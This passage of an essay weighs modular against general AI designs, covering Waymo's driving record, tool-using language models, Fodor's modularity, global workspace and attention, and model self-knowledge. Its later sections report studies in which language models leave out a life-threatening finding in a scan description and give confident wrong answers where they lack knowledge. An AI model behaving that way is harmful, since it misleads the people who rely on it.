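*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley and colleagues at Google, calls this problem CACE, short for "changing anything changes everything". In ordinary software, a programmer can replace the part of a chess engine that lists legal moves with a faster one without affecting the rest of the engine, as long as the lists stay the same. A learned part has no exact specification for a replacement to match, and other parts may have learned to work around its mistakes.

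The salt machine shows how this happens. Suppose its probe reads 0.1 percentage points too high, so soup with 0.9 per cent salt registers as 1.0. A second module has learned from guests' ratings that people like soup that registers as 1.0. When an engineer corrects the probe, the machine adds salt until the soup really contains 1.0 per cent, and guests complain. Correcting the probe made the soup worse because the second module had learned from the old readings.

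Sculley and colleagues warned in particular about stacking one learned correction on another, because a system can reach a state in which improving any single part makes the whole worse. The usual remedy is to retrain and retest everything downstream of a change. This is sensible, but it gives up much of the advantage of modules, because a finished module can no longer be set aside and forgotten, as Hora's finished groups could.

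### Who is driving?

Self-driving cars are useful for comparing the two approaches because engineers have tried both and crashes are recorded. The traditional design has a perception module that turns sensor data into a list of objects with positions and speeds, a prediction module that estimates where each object will go, and a planning module that chooses a path. A human driver who sees a cyclist glance over one shoulder expects a turn, but the prediction module can't use that glance if the perception module passes on only "cyclist, 15 km/h, heading north".

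An end-to-end network can in principle use the glance, because training adjusts the whole network according to how well it drives. Training also puts more weight on avoiding serious mistakes, such as missing a child, than minor ones, such as misjudging the width of a hedge. But engineers have no list of detected objects to check, so when the car does something odd, it may be hard to tell whether the network failed to detect something or detected it and responded badly.

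Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, has moved far from the traditional design but has not entirely abandoned it. In 2018 its researchers described ChauffeurNet, a network that learned to plan by imitating human drivers but still relied on a separate perception system. In 2024 they described EMMA, a research model that used a single network, built on Google's Gemini, to turn camera images into a planned path. It could process only a few images at a time and didn't use the cars' laser or radar sensors. In December 2025 the company described a compromise for its actual cars. Training can adjust the system from end to end, but it still produces explicit descriptions of objects and roads, and a separate layer checks the planned path.

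Waymo's cars have done very well on ordinary streets. By the company's own count, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

An outside study supports this. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a safety institute funded by insurers, reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police. These figures don't show which design is better, because nobody has run the same cars on the same streets with a different design. MIT researcher Bryan Reimer also points out that Waymo keeps changing its software, so the cars that drove many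 of those miles may be quite unlike today's.

Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, where its cars have had problems. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that three of them entered a construction closure on a California freeway on November 5, 2026. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11 the state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. The company says nobody was hurt and there were no collisions.

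It was also the second such pause of the year. Waymo stopped its freeway rides after similar incidents in May, then recalled nearly 3,900 cars over the problem (Claims Journal, *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds*, 2026). It began restoring the rides in late July, but by November the cars were driving into construction zones again.

George Hotz's complaint about the "cone guy" seems relevant here. A car could detect every cone, steer between them and still be wrong, because a row of cones across a lane means people have closed the road. The police cars were a similar case. They were moving vehicles with a gap beside them that other drivers were not meant to use. A rule for cones is easy to write, but a closure can also involve flares, a parked lorry or a man waving his arms.

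Waymo's record is still a problem for critics of skill modules, who claim that a skill that works in the real world needs much of a general mind. Its cars drive in busy cities more safely than people do, yet they can't do unrelated tasks such as cooking. The critics can reply that the cars get some help. Sataua notes that remote staff step in when cars run into problems, and Waymo's newer design includes a model with considerable general knowledge about what things on the road mean. That reply seems fair, but critics who make it concede that a specialist can do most of a difficult real-world job with much less than a whole mind.

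### A language model with tools

In 2026, developers usually join AI programs by having a general language model call the others as tools. A developer gives the model a written description of each tool, such as "chess engine: takes a position, returns the best move". To use a tool, the model writes a request in an agreed format. Ordinary software reads the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model is working from. The model then continues, and may call another tool.

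This solves several problems that made older designs fail. The tools don't need to communicate with each other, because the model can translate between them. The model can read a description of a tool it has never used, so adding a tool often requires no training. It can also handle replies that nobody planned for, such as an error message about a chess position with two white kings.

The language model can't recover information that never reached it. If the camera misreads the board, the language model passes on the wrong position, and the engine returns an excellent move for that position instead of the real one. Changing one part can also disrupt the rest. Developers who have spent months adjusting their instructions to one model often have to redo some of that work when they switch to another.

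The model's real advantage over a simple chain is that it can notice a failure and try again, which removes the assumption behind pⁿ that nothing repairs errors. Suppose each step works with probability p, the system notices a failure with probability d, and it then gets one more try. Each step now succeeds with probability

p + (1 − p) × d × p.

If each attempt at a step succeeds 90% of the time, and the system detects 80% of its failures and retries those steps once, each step succeeds 97.2% of the time. The chance of completing a ten-step dinner then rises from 35% to 75%. Better failure detection can therefore raise the chance of success as much as better cooking can. But a program can detect that it has dropped an egg only if it can predict, at least roughly, what should have happened to the egg, and it cannot remake a burned sauce if there is no cream left.

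### Could you stitch a general AI together?

Some people conclude that general AI won't need a single general program. Specialist programs already exist for chess, arithmetic, speech and pictures, and a manager program could give each job to the right one. As in a company, the manager wouldn't have to be better than the specialists at their jobs. Early supporters could point out that ChatGPT played chess badly in 2023, but would beat any human if connected to a chess engine. They expected combined systems to stay ahead because specialists are cheaper and better at their own jobs, and because there is no need to train a model to do what a free program already does.

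Much of this has held up. A chess engine still beats every general model, and a calculator is more reliable at arithmetic than a network that has to learn it. Most AI products now combine a model with ordinary software.

But general models have also learned to do much of what specialist modules were meant to do. The best of them now play chess as well as strong amateurs without an engine, and many handle text, images and sound in one network. Using a separate program for each of these tasks would have looked sensible in 2023 but rather overcomplicated by 2026.

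Joining modules is also harder when they have to share more than a short message. A chess engine can send a language model a score of −8 for a move, and the model can repeat it to the guest, but the guest will also want to know why the move got that score. Bhaskar and colleagues' system, Queen, can explain its moves, but it needed connecting layers larger than its chess network.

The comparison with a company hides the main difficulty, since every job in a company goes to somebody who already has common sense. An accountant who finds a fire in the filing room doesn't need a fire module. A chess engine in the same room will go on looking for the best move, so the manager has to think of everything that its specialists can't. It has to turn an untidy situation into a question that one of them can answer, recognise a silly answer, and deal with whatever falls between them. (Using general agents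 in place of narrow tools gives each worker more sense, though groups of agents can misbehave in ways of their own.)

Removing parts from a system of joined modules shows which part makes it general. A language model that loses its chess engine plays worse chess but can still discuss other subjects. Removing the language model instead leaves the chess engine, calculator and speech program as three separate programs. People can therefore build a very capable system by joining modules, as long as one of them is already fairly general. Nobody has yet produced that generality by joining narrow specialists under the control of another narrow program.

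The manager also has to decide which specialist to use, and when. If the visitor says "your move" just as smoke starts to come from the kitchen, a manager that only matches requests to specialists' descriptions would choose the chess engine, even though the smoke is more urgent.

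## Deciding what is relevant

While the visitor is thinking about a move, the kitchen begins to smell faintly of gas. A person playing at home would stop, check the hob, open a window and avoid touching the light switch. The dinner host should do the same, but its chess module has no rule for this because gas has nothing to do with chess.

A designer who added the rule "if you smell gas, stop playing" would need similar rules for water coming through the ceiling, a cry from the bathroom, and a visitor who goes quiet after eating a walnut. The gas rule would also sometimes be wrong, because the visitor may have just relit a burner or brought a durian, a fruit whose smell has led people to evacuate buildings over suspected gas leaks. So the host has to notice that the smell matters, interrupt the game, and find the right knowledge among everything it knows, most of which is useless at that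 moment.

### Fodor's nine marks

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that perception and language might well be modular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009, last revised July 2025) lists his nine marks of a module.

| Mark | What it means | Example in people |
|---|---|---|
| Domain specificity | It handles a narrow range of inputs | Recognising faces |
| Mandatory operation | It runs whether you want it to or not | English speakers can't hear English as mere noise |
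| Limited central access | The rest of the mind gets the result without the steps | You know what a sentence means but not how you worked it out |
| Speed | It takes half a second or less | People can repeat speech a quarter of a second behind the speaker |
| Encapsulation | It can't use information held elsewhere | Two lines still look unequal after you have measured them |
| Shallow outputs | Its results are simple and general | "Dog" rather than "proton" |
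| Fixed neural architecture | It has its own brain circuitry | An area that detects motion |
| Specific breakdowns | Damage can remove it and spare the rest | Some brain injuries mainly affect face recognition |
| Characteristic development | It appears on a schedule | Single words at about 12 months |

Fodor counted a system as a module if it had most of these to a fair degree. Encapsulation mattered most to him, partly because it explains some of the others, such as speed. A system that consults less information can finish sooner. Smell seems to fit reasonably well. You can't decide not to smell gas, and learning that a fruit is causing the smell doesn't make the smell go away.

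Critics dispute even this part of Fodor's theory. In one experiment, listeners heard a sentence in which a noise hid the start of a word ending in "eel". They heard "wheel" if the sentence later mentioned an axle and "peel" if it mentioned an orange, so speech perception seems to use meaning.

### Why beliefs are different

Fodor's better-known claim is that the central processes, such as forming beliefs and deciding what to do, are not modular. He gave two reasons.

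Any fact may bear on any other, so nobody could list in advance all the facts that might matter. Fodor called this property isotropy. His example was that "our botany constrains our astronomy", if only we could see the connection. In the kitchen, a fact about fruit bears on a belief about pipes. The memory that an engineer serviced the boiler this morning, or that the neighbours are having their drains repaired, might also bear on it.

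The other is that people judge a belief partly by how well it fits with everything else they believe. Fodor called this property Quinean, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. A loose pipe would explain the smell, and so would a burglar gassing the household. The burglar theory is worse because it is more complicated and would require changing many other beliefs. But simplicity is a property of the whole set of beliefs, so a system can't measure it by checking a few of them.

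Forming a belief may require consulting anything the mind knows, which an encapsulated system can't do. Fodor concluded that belief formation is not encapsulated and therefore not modular. He also thought this made it hard for psychologists to study, because scientists make progress by studying parts that behave much the same in isolation as they do in the whole system. He wrote that the more global a mental process is, "the less anybody understands it".

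In that case, engineers could hope to build the senses and the speech system in the host's diagram as modules, but the part between them that decides about the gas would have to work in some other way.

### The frame problem

Fodor connected this difficulty with the frame problem, which the AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had described in 1969. They were using logic to describe what actions change, and found that they also had to state what actions don't change. For example, moving a chess piece doesn't change the colour of the walls. With 100 possible actions and 1,000 facts, a programmer might need nearly 100,000 such statements.

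Logicians found shorter ways to say that everything stays the same unless something changes it. But a robot still has to work out what its action does change. Dennett illustrated this with a robot whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The robot rescues the battery by pulling out the wagon it sits on, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of each action. It has just proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and is starting a proof about how many times the wheels will turn, when the bomb explodes. The third robot can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but it is still picking out thousands of irrelevant ones to ignore when the bomb goes off.

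Fodor used "frame problem" in this wider sense, to mean the problem of finding what matters without examining everything else. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) describes the same shift, from a technical problem about unchanging facts to a general problem of selecting what is relevant.

Language models still make some of the old mistakes. *ProRAC* (2025), which tests reasoning about actions, reports that the models sometimes fail to update the states of relevant objects. They also make errors about indirect effects and the conditions an action requires. In the kitchen, a system might correctly record that it has turned off the hob but not that the soup is now cooling or that the room is still full of gas.

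### Sorting the inputs

Fodor later objected to the idea that a mind could consist only of specialised modules. When the smell arrives, something has to send it to the module for danger rather than the one for seasoning or small talk. A module that can process only one kind of input can't sort the others, so at least one part of the mind has to be general.

The psychologist Clark Barrett answered with a comparison to enzymes, which float among many molecules and bind only to those that fit them. In his model, the senses put their results into a shared pool, and each specialist responds to whatever matches its template, so nothing has to sort the results first.

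This is a good answer to the routing problem, but something still has to decide which specialist's response the host acts on. A template that matches a sulphurous smell will match the durian as well as the leak, and the chess specialist will be responding to the board at the same time.

### Modules all the way through

Other philosophers and psychologists defend massive modularity, the view that the whole mind is modular, including the parts that reason and decide. Carruthers, in *The Mind is a System of Modules Shaped by Natural Selection*, starts with a much looser notion of a module as a separable part with a function, like the tape deck in a hi-fi. Even this view doesn't require a chess module. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that people who believe in mental faculties don't usually propose a separate one for each thing a person can do.

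Carruthers reverses Fodor's argument. If the mind is a computer, and no computer could search everything it knows each time it formed a belief, then the mind must consist of parts that each search less. Searching everything looks impractical because even 100 beliefs can be combined in about 10³⁰ ways.

This argument depends on what encapsulation means. Carruthers, in *Moderately massive modularity*, follows Dan Sperber in saying that it limits the information a module consults while it works, not the inputs it can receive. Carruthers later loosened the definition further, allowing a module to draw on outside information as long as it can't draw on all of it. The philosopher Richard Samuels objected that the argument doesn't prove even this much. A system has to avoid looking at everything if it is to finish in time, but it can still be free to look at any particular thing, just as a person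 in a library can take down any book without reading them all.

What the system needs is a cheap way to choose the book. With Deirdre Wilson, Sperber had proposed that information is more relevant the more it changes what you believe, and less relevant the more effort it takes to process. Carruthers describes a simple module for deciding what to do:

1. Take the strongest current desire, for example that everyone should be safe.
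2. Search memory for something that would bring it about, such as turning off the gas.
3. Check whether this is possible here and now. If it is, do it.
4. If not, search for a way to make it possible, such as moving the pan that blocks the tap.
5. After a fixed number of steps, give up and move on to the next strongest desire.

Any belief could enter this process, but each step is simple enough to program. Carruthers admits that human reasoning is far more flexible. The procedure also starts too late to help with the gas, because the host's strongest desire before anybody notices the smell may be to save its bishop. Some other module has to produce the desire for safety.

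Carruthers responds to Fodor's point about botany and astronomy by arguing that science is a poor model of everyday thinking. Science is social and has a great deal of outside support, most of which one person in a kitchen lacks. This seems right, though the durian example shows that everyday thinking can also require connecting distant subjects.

Some experiments suggest that information can fail to cross from one part of the mind to another. If a rat sees where food is in a rectangular box and is then disoriented, it searches equally often in the correct corner and the one diagonally opposite, which has the same shape, even if a distinctive pattern on one wall would tell them apart. Young children do much the same in a room with one coloured wall. Adults normally use the colour, but they stop doing so if they have to repeat speech at the same time. Repeating a complicated rhythm doesn't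 have this effect. Carruthers infers that language brings together information from modules that otherwise can't share it.

### Woodward and Cowie's reply

Many defenders of massive modularity also argue that natural selection would have produced a fast, specialised mechanism for each problem our ancestors faced, such as finding food, choosing mates and detecting cheats. Woodward and Cowie object in *The Mind is not (just) a System of Modules* that early humans lived through unstable climates and social conditions, which would have favoured flexible learning. They also deny that each task needs its own mechanism, because evolution usually reuses existing structures. Feathers, for example, first kept animals warm and later helped them fly. Listing the things people can do is therefore not a reliable way to identify the parts of the mind.

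Woodward and Cowie then use the frame problem against the modular view. A decision such as whether to cooperate with somebody depends on a wide range of beliefs, so the modules have to work together. No fixed hierarchy for passing results up would suit every situation, so a "module integration module" would have to assess which results matter, decide what outcome would be good, and work out how to get there. They say this is Fodor's central process under another name.

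They concede that they can't explain how people decide what is relevant either. They claim only that calling the mind a set of modules doesn't help explain it. Galen made a similar complaint in the second century, that writers call the cause of something a "faculty" when they don't know what that cause really is.

The 2025 revision of the Stanford entry still favours Fodor on the central question. It finds few compelling general arguments for massive modularity and little evidence for it from brain injuries. People who do well at one kind of high-level thinking also tend to do well at others, which suggests a shared mechanism, although separate modules with some parts in common would produce the same pattern. But the entry also notes that Fodor's argument rules out only central modules of his own strict kind.

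Some researchers think the two sides are talking past each other, because by "module" one means a specialised part and the other means an encapsulated one. Others deny this. The choice of definition makes little difference to somebody building the host, because under either definition something has to connect the smell with the right knowledge. Engineers have tried several ways of doing that.

### Competing for a stage

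The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s that specialised processes in the brain work in parallel and compete to put information on a small shared stage, the global workspace. The winning information then goes to all the processes at once.

The broadcast solves the engineering problem of getting urgent information to a busy module. *"Theater of Mind" for LLMs* (2026) contrasts the broadcast with the common design in which AI programs share a passive store of notes. If the smell module wrote "gas" in the notes, the chess module wouldn't receive the warning until it next read them. A broadcast reaches the chess module in the middle of a move, so a designer can program that module to stop playing.

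*Cognibit* (2026) describes a simple version of the competition, which runs every tenth of a second. Each module calculates a score for how important its information is, the highest score wins if it passes a threshold of 0.7, and the system broadcasts the winner's content. The module for emotion, for instance, uses the formula

score = 0.2 + 0.8 × emotional intensity.

Suppose the host's modules all used formulas like this, with intensity running from 0 to 1. (The real system also rescales the scores.) A tense chess position with an intensity of 0.75 would score 0.80, and a faint smell of gas with an intensity of 0.3 would score 0.44. The host would go on playing until the smell became more intense than the game. A designer could give any smell of gas a score of 0.95, but then the smell of the durian would keep winning the competition all evening. The competition only compares scores, so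 the designer has to know what matters when writing the formulas.

A system could learn the scores instead. According to *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026), current language agents with a workspace don't yet learn from results what to let into it. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, trained the competition itself, in a small language model whose modules communicate only through a workspace. One module knows who is holding each object and another knows where each person is. To answer "Where is the football?", the model works like this:

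1. The first module finds that Jeff has the football.
2. The modules' messages compete, and all modules receive a weighted mixture of them.
3. The second module uses the broadcast to look up Jeff, who is in the room.
4. The model answers "room".

To check that the second module was using the message, He and Wu swapped in a message from a different story, in which Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. In the original story, Bill is in the hospital. The model gave the equivalent of "hospital" in 97% of cases, which was only possible if the second module combined the new message with its own memory. So a broadcast can change what another module looks up, which is what the host needs when it smells gas. But these worlds contain only four objects, four people and four places, and the designers fixed which module answers each type of question.

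Large models seem to develop something similar without anybody designing it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a small set of internal patterns in its model Claude, each linked to a word. When researchers replaced the pattern for France with the one for China, Claude changed its answers about the capital, language, continent and currency, so several processes were using the same information. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory for the brain, note several close similarities in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026).

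In one of Anthropic's examples, a user mentions taking a dangerous dose of medicine without seeming to realise the danger. In the finished model, patterns for "WARNING" and "dangerous" appear while it is still reading the message. Before the last phase of training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, they appeared only once the model began to reply. Training apparently made the model detect the danger earlier, but the engineers never wrote a rule about doses and can't identify one now.

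### Attention over everything in view

The usual controller in 2026 is a language model that chooses among tools. It finds relevant information with a mechanism called attention. Suppose the model's text so far includes the last chess move, a report of a faint smell of gas, and a note that the soup is simmering. To decide what comes next, the model does the following many times over:

1. It computes a query, a list of numbers that works like a search request.
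2. It compares the query with a similar list, called a key, for each earlier piece of text. A closer match gets a higher score, s.
3. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, where the weight of item i is exp(sᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(s) over all items.
4. It mixes information from all the items in proportion to their weights.

If the scores are 2 for the chess move, 1 for the gas and 0 for the soup, the weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. If training has led the model to give the gas a score of 5 instead, the gas gets 95%.

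Attention weakens the case for massive modularity. According to Carruthers, almost everyone accepted that a process with access to everything would be hopelessly slow. With 100,000 word fragments in view, a model that compares each fragment with all the earlier ones makes about 5 billion comparisons, a large but practical number. The number stays manageable because the model compares pairs instead of trying every combination, which is roughly in line with Samuels's objection.

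It is a less complete answer to Fodor. The gas can affect the decision only if a sensor detects it and another program puts the reading into the text. After that, everything depends on the scores. Engineers know how the model calculates them, but the calculation uses millions or billions of numbers set by training, and nobody can tell from those numbers why gas gets a 5 or whether a hissing sound would too. The selection of what is relevant now depends on those numbers. In practice it often works very well, which nobody achieved with handwritten rules.

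### A small language for each subject

*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different way to reconcile specialised modules with open-ended knowledge. It compares each module to a small programming language. SQL, for example, is a language for searching databases. It contains no information about flats or stations, but a programmer can use it to find cheap flats near a station by supplying those facts for each search.

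Their main example is memo, a programming language for reasoning about what people know and want. Its built-in words include "knows", "wants", "thinks" and "chooses". It can also call programs written in other languages. In one demonstration it used a physics simulator to infer that somebody who jumps is probably jumping over a hidden wall. The teams behind memo and the simulator had never communicated, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to join separate modules.

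The facts still have to come from somewhere, and Chandra and colleagues get them from a language model. In the problem they gave it, Travis lives in San Diego and wants to visit Rachel, who studies at a University of California campus. He looks up which campus she attends and buys a plane ticket. Does he think she is at Irvine?

The language model listed nine campuses and three ways to travel, and scored how attractive each combination would be. It then wrote a short memo program in which Travis knows the campus and tends to choose the more attractive option. These are four of the nine rows, with the chance of flying calculated from the scores.

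| Campus | Drive | Train | Plane | Chance that Travis flies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | 1 | 0 | 5 | 97.6% |
| Santa Barbara | 3 | 1 | 2 | 24.5% |
| Irvine | 4 | 2 | −2 | 0.2% |
| San Diego | 5 | 2 | −5 | 0.004% |

The chance of flying is exp(plane) divided by exp(drive) + exp(train) + exp(plane). The program also has a constant for how reliably Travis picks the best option, set to 1 here. To infer the campus from the ticket, memo divides the chance of flying for each campus by the total for all nine, which is about 3.67. Irvine's probability falls from 1 in 9, or 11%, to 0.06%, and Berkeley's rises to 27%.

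The division of labour is useful because the probability calculation is the same every time and anyone can inspect and dispute the scores. When Chandra and colleagues asked whether it is faster to drive from Boston to Dartmouth or to Yale, the language model identified the question as not involving anyone's beliefs and didn't use memo.

But the language model did all the selecting. It included distance and left out Rachel's degree subject. If Travis were afraid of driving, the model would have had to include that too. The proposal therefore explains well how a specialist can use outside knowledge, but leaves the choice of knowledge to a trained network. It also starts from a question that somebody has asked, whereas the host has to judge whether the smell of gas is more important than the bishop without being asked.

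### What models leave out

*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested something close to this. The idea comes from an experiment in which people counting basketball passes failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit. In a later version, 83% of radiologists searching lung scans for nodules failed to report a gorilla in the image.

Shin wrote 64 descriptions of scans that each mentioned a lung nodule and a separate, life-threatening problem, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When asked to report everything significant, four language models mentioned the dangerous problem nearly every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, they mentioned it much less often:

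| Model | Reported the danger when asked about the nodule |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 8% |

When told to report only the nodule and mention nothing else, all four models left out the collapsed lung every time. This is less worrying, since they were following instructions. The request for a detailed work-up is a fairer test, because most doctors who asked for one would still want to hear about the collapsed lung.

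These results suggest that models sometimes recognise a danger without mentioning it. However, the models tested are well behind the best ones of December 2026, and one leading model in Shin's wider group of seven reliably reported dangers. Tests with pictures suggest the same. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) examines 61 cases in which vision-language models detected a hazard when asked about it but judged the scene safe. These hazards were no smaller than the ones the models judged correctly.

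Using information selectively may also be harder to learn than detecting it. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, followed a vision-language model through training. Information about objects and their colours could be read from the model's internal state early on, but the model only later learned to pick out reliably what a question required.

As a remedy, Shin also tried adding a second, separate process with an open-ended instruction to look for anything important. In 24 test cases, it restored every finding that the first process had left out. The dinner host could similarly have a second model that ignores the chess and keeps checking whether anything else needs attention. That model would need access to the smell and information about the durian.

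## Self-knowledge as a component

A second model could keep checking the kitchen for gas, but the host also needs to monitor itself. Suppose the visitor brings a bag of mushrooms from the woods and asks whether they are safe to eat. The host has plenty of text about mushrooms to draw on and could argue fluently for either answer. The visitor would be much safer if the host could tell that it didn't know.

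Sapience includes reasoning about oneself, which chess, cooking and joke modules don't provide, however good they are. A designer might therefore add a box labelled "self" to the diagram. Whether that label is any better than the others depends on what the box takes in and what it does.

### Three layers

*Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind* (Sloman, 2002) divides the processes of a mind into three layers that evolved at different times. The oldest layer runs many automatic reactions at once, such as pulling the host's arm back from a hot pan. The next layer deliberates. It compares possible futures, such as what would happen if the host added the cream now, and makes plans. The newest layer, which Sloman calls meta-management, monitors and evaluates the other two and can to some extent redirect them. Some animals may have only the first layer or the first two.

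In Sloman's account, the third and top layer can partly lose control of attention. Someone who has made a fool of themselves at dinner, for example, may keep going over it even though they know it's pointless.

Sloman also adds an alarm system that receives signals from every part of the mind and can interrupt any of them. It has to be fast, so it matches patterns instead of reasoning and will sometimes be wrong, as with the durian. A filter with an adjustable threshold protects slow thinking from too many interruptions.

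Sloman's description of the third layer is general, but it is easy enough to fill in for the dinner host:

| What comes in | What could go out |
|---|---|
| The chess search has gone back and forth between the same two moves for four minutes | Stop and play one of them |
| The plan predicted that the sauce would thicken by now, and it hasn't | Drop the plan and make another |
| The answer about the mushrooms rests on one vague description | Hold the answer back and admit not knowing |
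| The durian has set off the gas alarm five times | Raise the alarm's threshold for that smell |

An engineer could already build what the first row describes. Tournament chess programs search for longer when their preferred move keeps changing and stop sooner when it has settled. The part that decides how long to search needs a clock and a record of recent preferred moves, but no knowledge of chess.

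The mushrooms are harder, because something has to judge how well the evidence supports the answer. If the monitor did this by identifying the mushrooms itself, it would need to know more about mushrooms than the part it was monitoring, which is one of the dangers Dennett listed. A separate monitor is most plausible when it can rely on cheap signs of trouble, such as elapsed time, a failed prediction, or two methods that give different answers. (The fourth row is also riskier than it looks, since the next smell may be gas.)

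### Mobus's four components

In *The Components of Sapience Explained*, Mobus uses "sapience" to mean something closer to wisdom and divides it into judgment, moral sentiment, systems perspective and strategic perspective. Judgment is the main processor. It receives input from the other three components and a report on the state of the world from what Mobus calls cleverness, meaning intelligence and creativity. It draws on tacit knowledge, such as the usual order of events in a restaurant, and sends judgments and intuitions back to guide cleverness. It can also make judgments about its own judgments, an ability that overlaps with Sloman's third layer.

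The distinction between cleverness and judgment is useful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's opinion, but the complaint would make little sense if wisdom were just more intelligence.

Mobus's scheme is a less complete building plan than Sloman's. Engineers have built reactions, as in Brooks's robots, and deliberation wherever someone can list the possible actions and their results, as in chess. They could build a pattern-based alarm, and a third layer for problems that are easy to detect. Mobus lists the inputs and outputs of judgment quite carefully, but its central step is to assemble the relevant tacit knowledge, and finding what is relevant is the problem Fodor couldn't solve. Strategic perspective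 is partly specified, since long-term planning is at least a recognisable kind of computation. Moral sentiment and systems perspective are still mostly unspecified beyond their names. Mobus says that the four describe functions and shouldn't be read as modules of the brain, so this isn't quite a criticism of him.

Mobus suggests measuring sapience by how much simple biases affect someone's decisions in complicated situations. For example, an estate agent may show buyers the best prospect last, because people tend to favour whatever they saw most recently. A designer could test whether the host always recommends the last wine it read about. This would help the designer recognise good judgment in a finished machine, but not work out how to build it.

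Self-knowledge is easier to study if we divide it into abilities we can test one at a time. The host should know what it doesn't know, predict whether it will succeed, report what is going on inside it, and notice and correct its errors.

### Knowing what it doesn't know

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. It measures how much a language model knows and also whether it recognises the gaps. The testing firm they work for now uses a version with 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm calls its measure of guessing the "hallucination rate", and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

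wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

So the rate covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly, and gives the share it answered wrongly instead of declining.

Leading models differ greatly. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

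The firm also publishes each model's accuracy and a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. From these we can work out roughly what happens to 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
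| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

Fable 5.2 answers by far the most questions correctly, but when it doesn't have the answer, it usually gives one anyway. Argon answers fewer than half correctly but rarely gives a wrong answer. Fable is the better host for a visitor who wants to win a quiz. I would prefer Argon for the question about the mushrooms, because a wrong answer could harm whoever eats the soup.

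General skill doesn't explain these differences, which suggests that knowing one's limits doesn't simply come with being capable. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Argon and GPT-6 Astra the same overall score, 53, on the firm's index of general ability. A month later, the guessing rate was 4% for Argon and 50% for Astra. The comparison is imperfect because the firm revised its index in between and the guessing rate now counts for 5% of it, but that is far too little to account for the gap.

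Newer models don't reliably guess less either. GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher overall than GPT-6 Astra, but its guessing rate rose from 50% to 59%. Carbon scored nine points higher than Argon and also guessed more often. Earlier in the year, however, Artificial Analysis (2026) found on a previous version of the test that the guessing rate fell from 92% for GPT-6 Astra's predecessor to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with only a modest gain in accuracy. A model's guessing rate and its knowledge can evidently change separately.

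A low rate doesn't prove self-knowledge, because the rate depends both on how well a model can tell what it knows and on how sure it has to be before it answers. A program that answered "I don't know" to everything would score 0%. One of the lowest rates on the firm's list, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, whose name suggests it is a very small model.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points, and declining earns nothing. A model that has a probability p of being right should answer if

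p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c / (1 + c).

If wrong answers carry no penalty, it should always guess. If c is 1, it should answer when it is more than 50% sure. For the mushrooms, c might be 1,000, and the host should answer only if it is more than 99.9% sure. Two models with equally good self-knowledge could therefore have very different guessing rates because their training rewarded different amounts of caution. One way to tell whether Argon knew its limits or was just cautious would be to make it answer the questions it declined. It would get nearly all of them wrong in the first case and many of them right in the second.

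### Predicting success

The visitor now asks for a soufflé. Before the host breaks any eggs, it should have some idea of whether the soufflé will rise.

*Looking Inward* (Binder et al., 2025) tested a simpler kind of prediction, asking whether a GPT-4, GPT-4o or Llama 3 model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on examples of that behaviour. The first model usually predicted better, which suggests that it had some information about itself that its behaviour didn't reveal. It had this advantage only on simple tasks similar to those in training.

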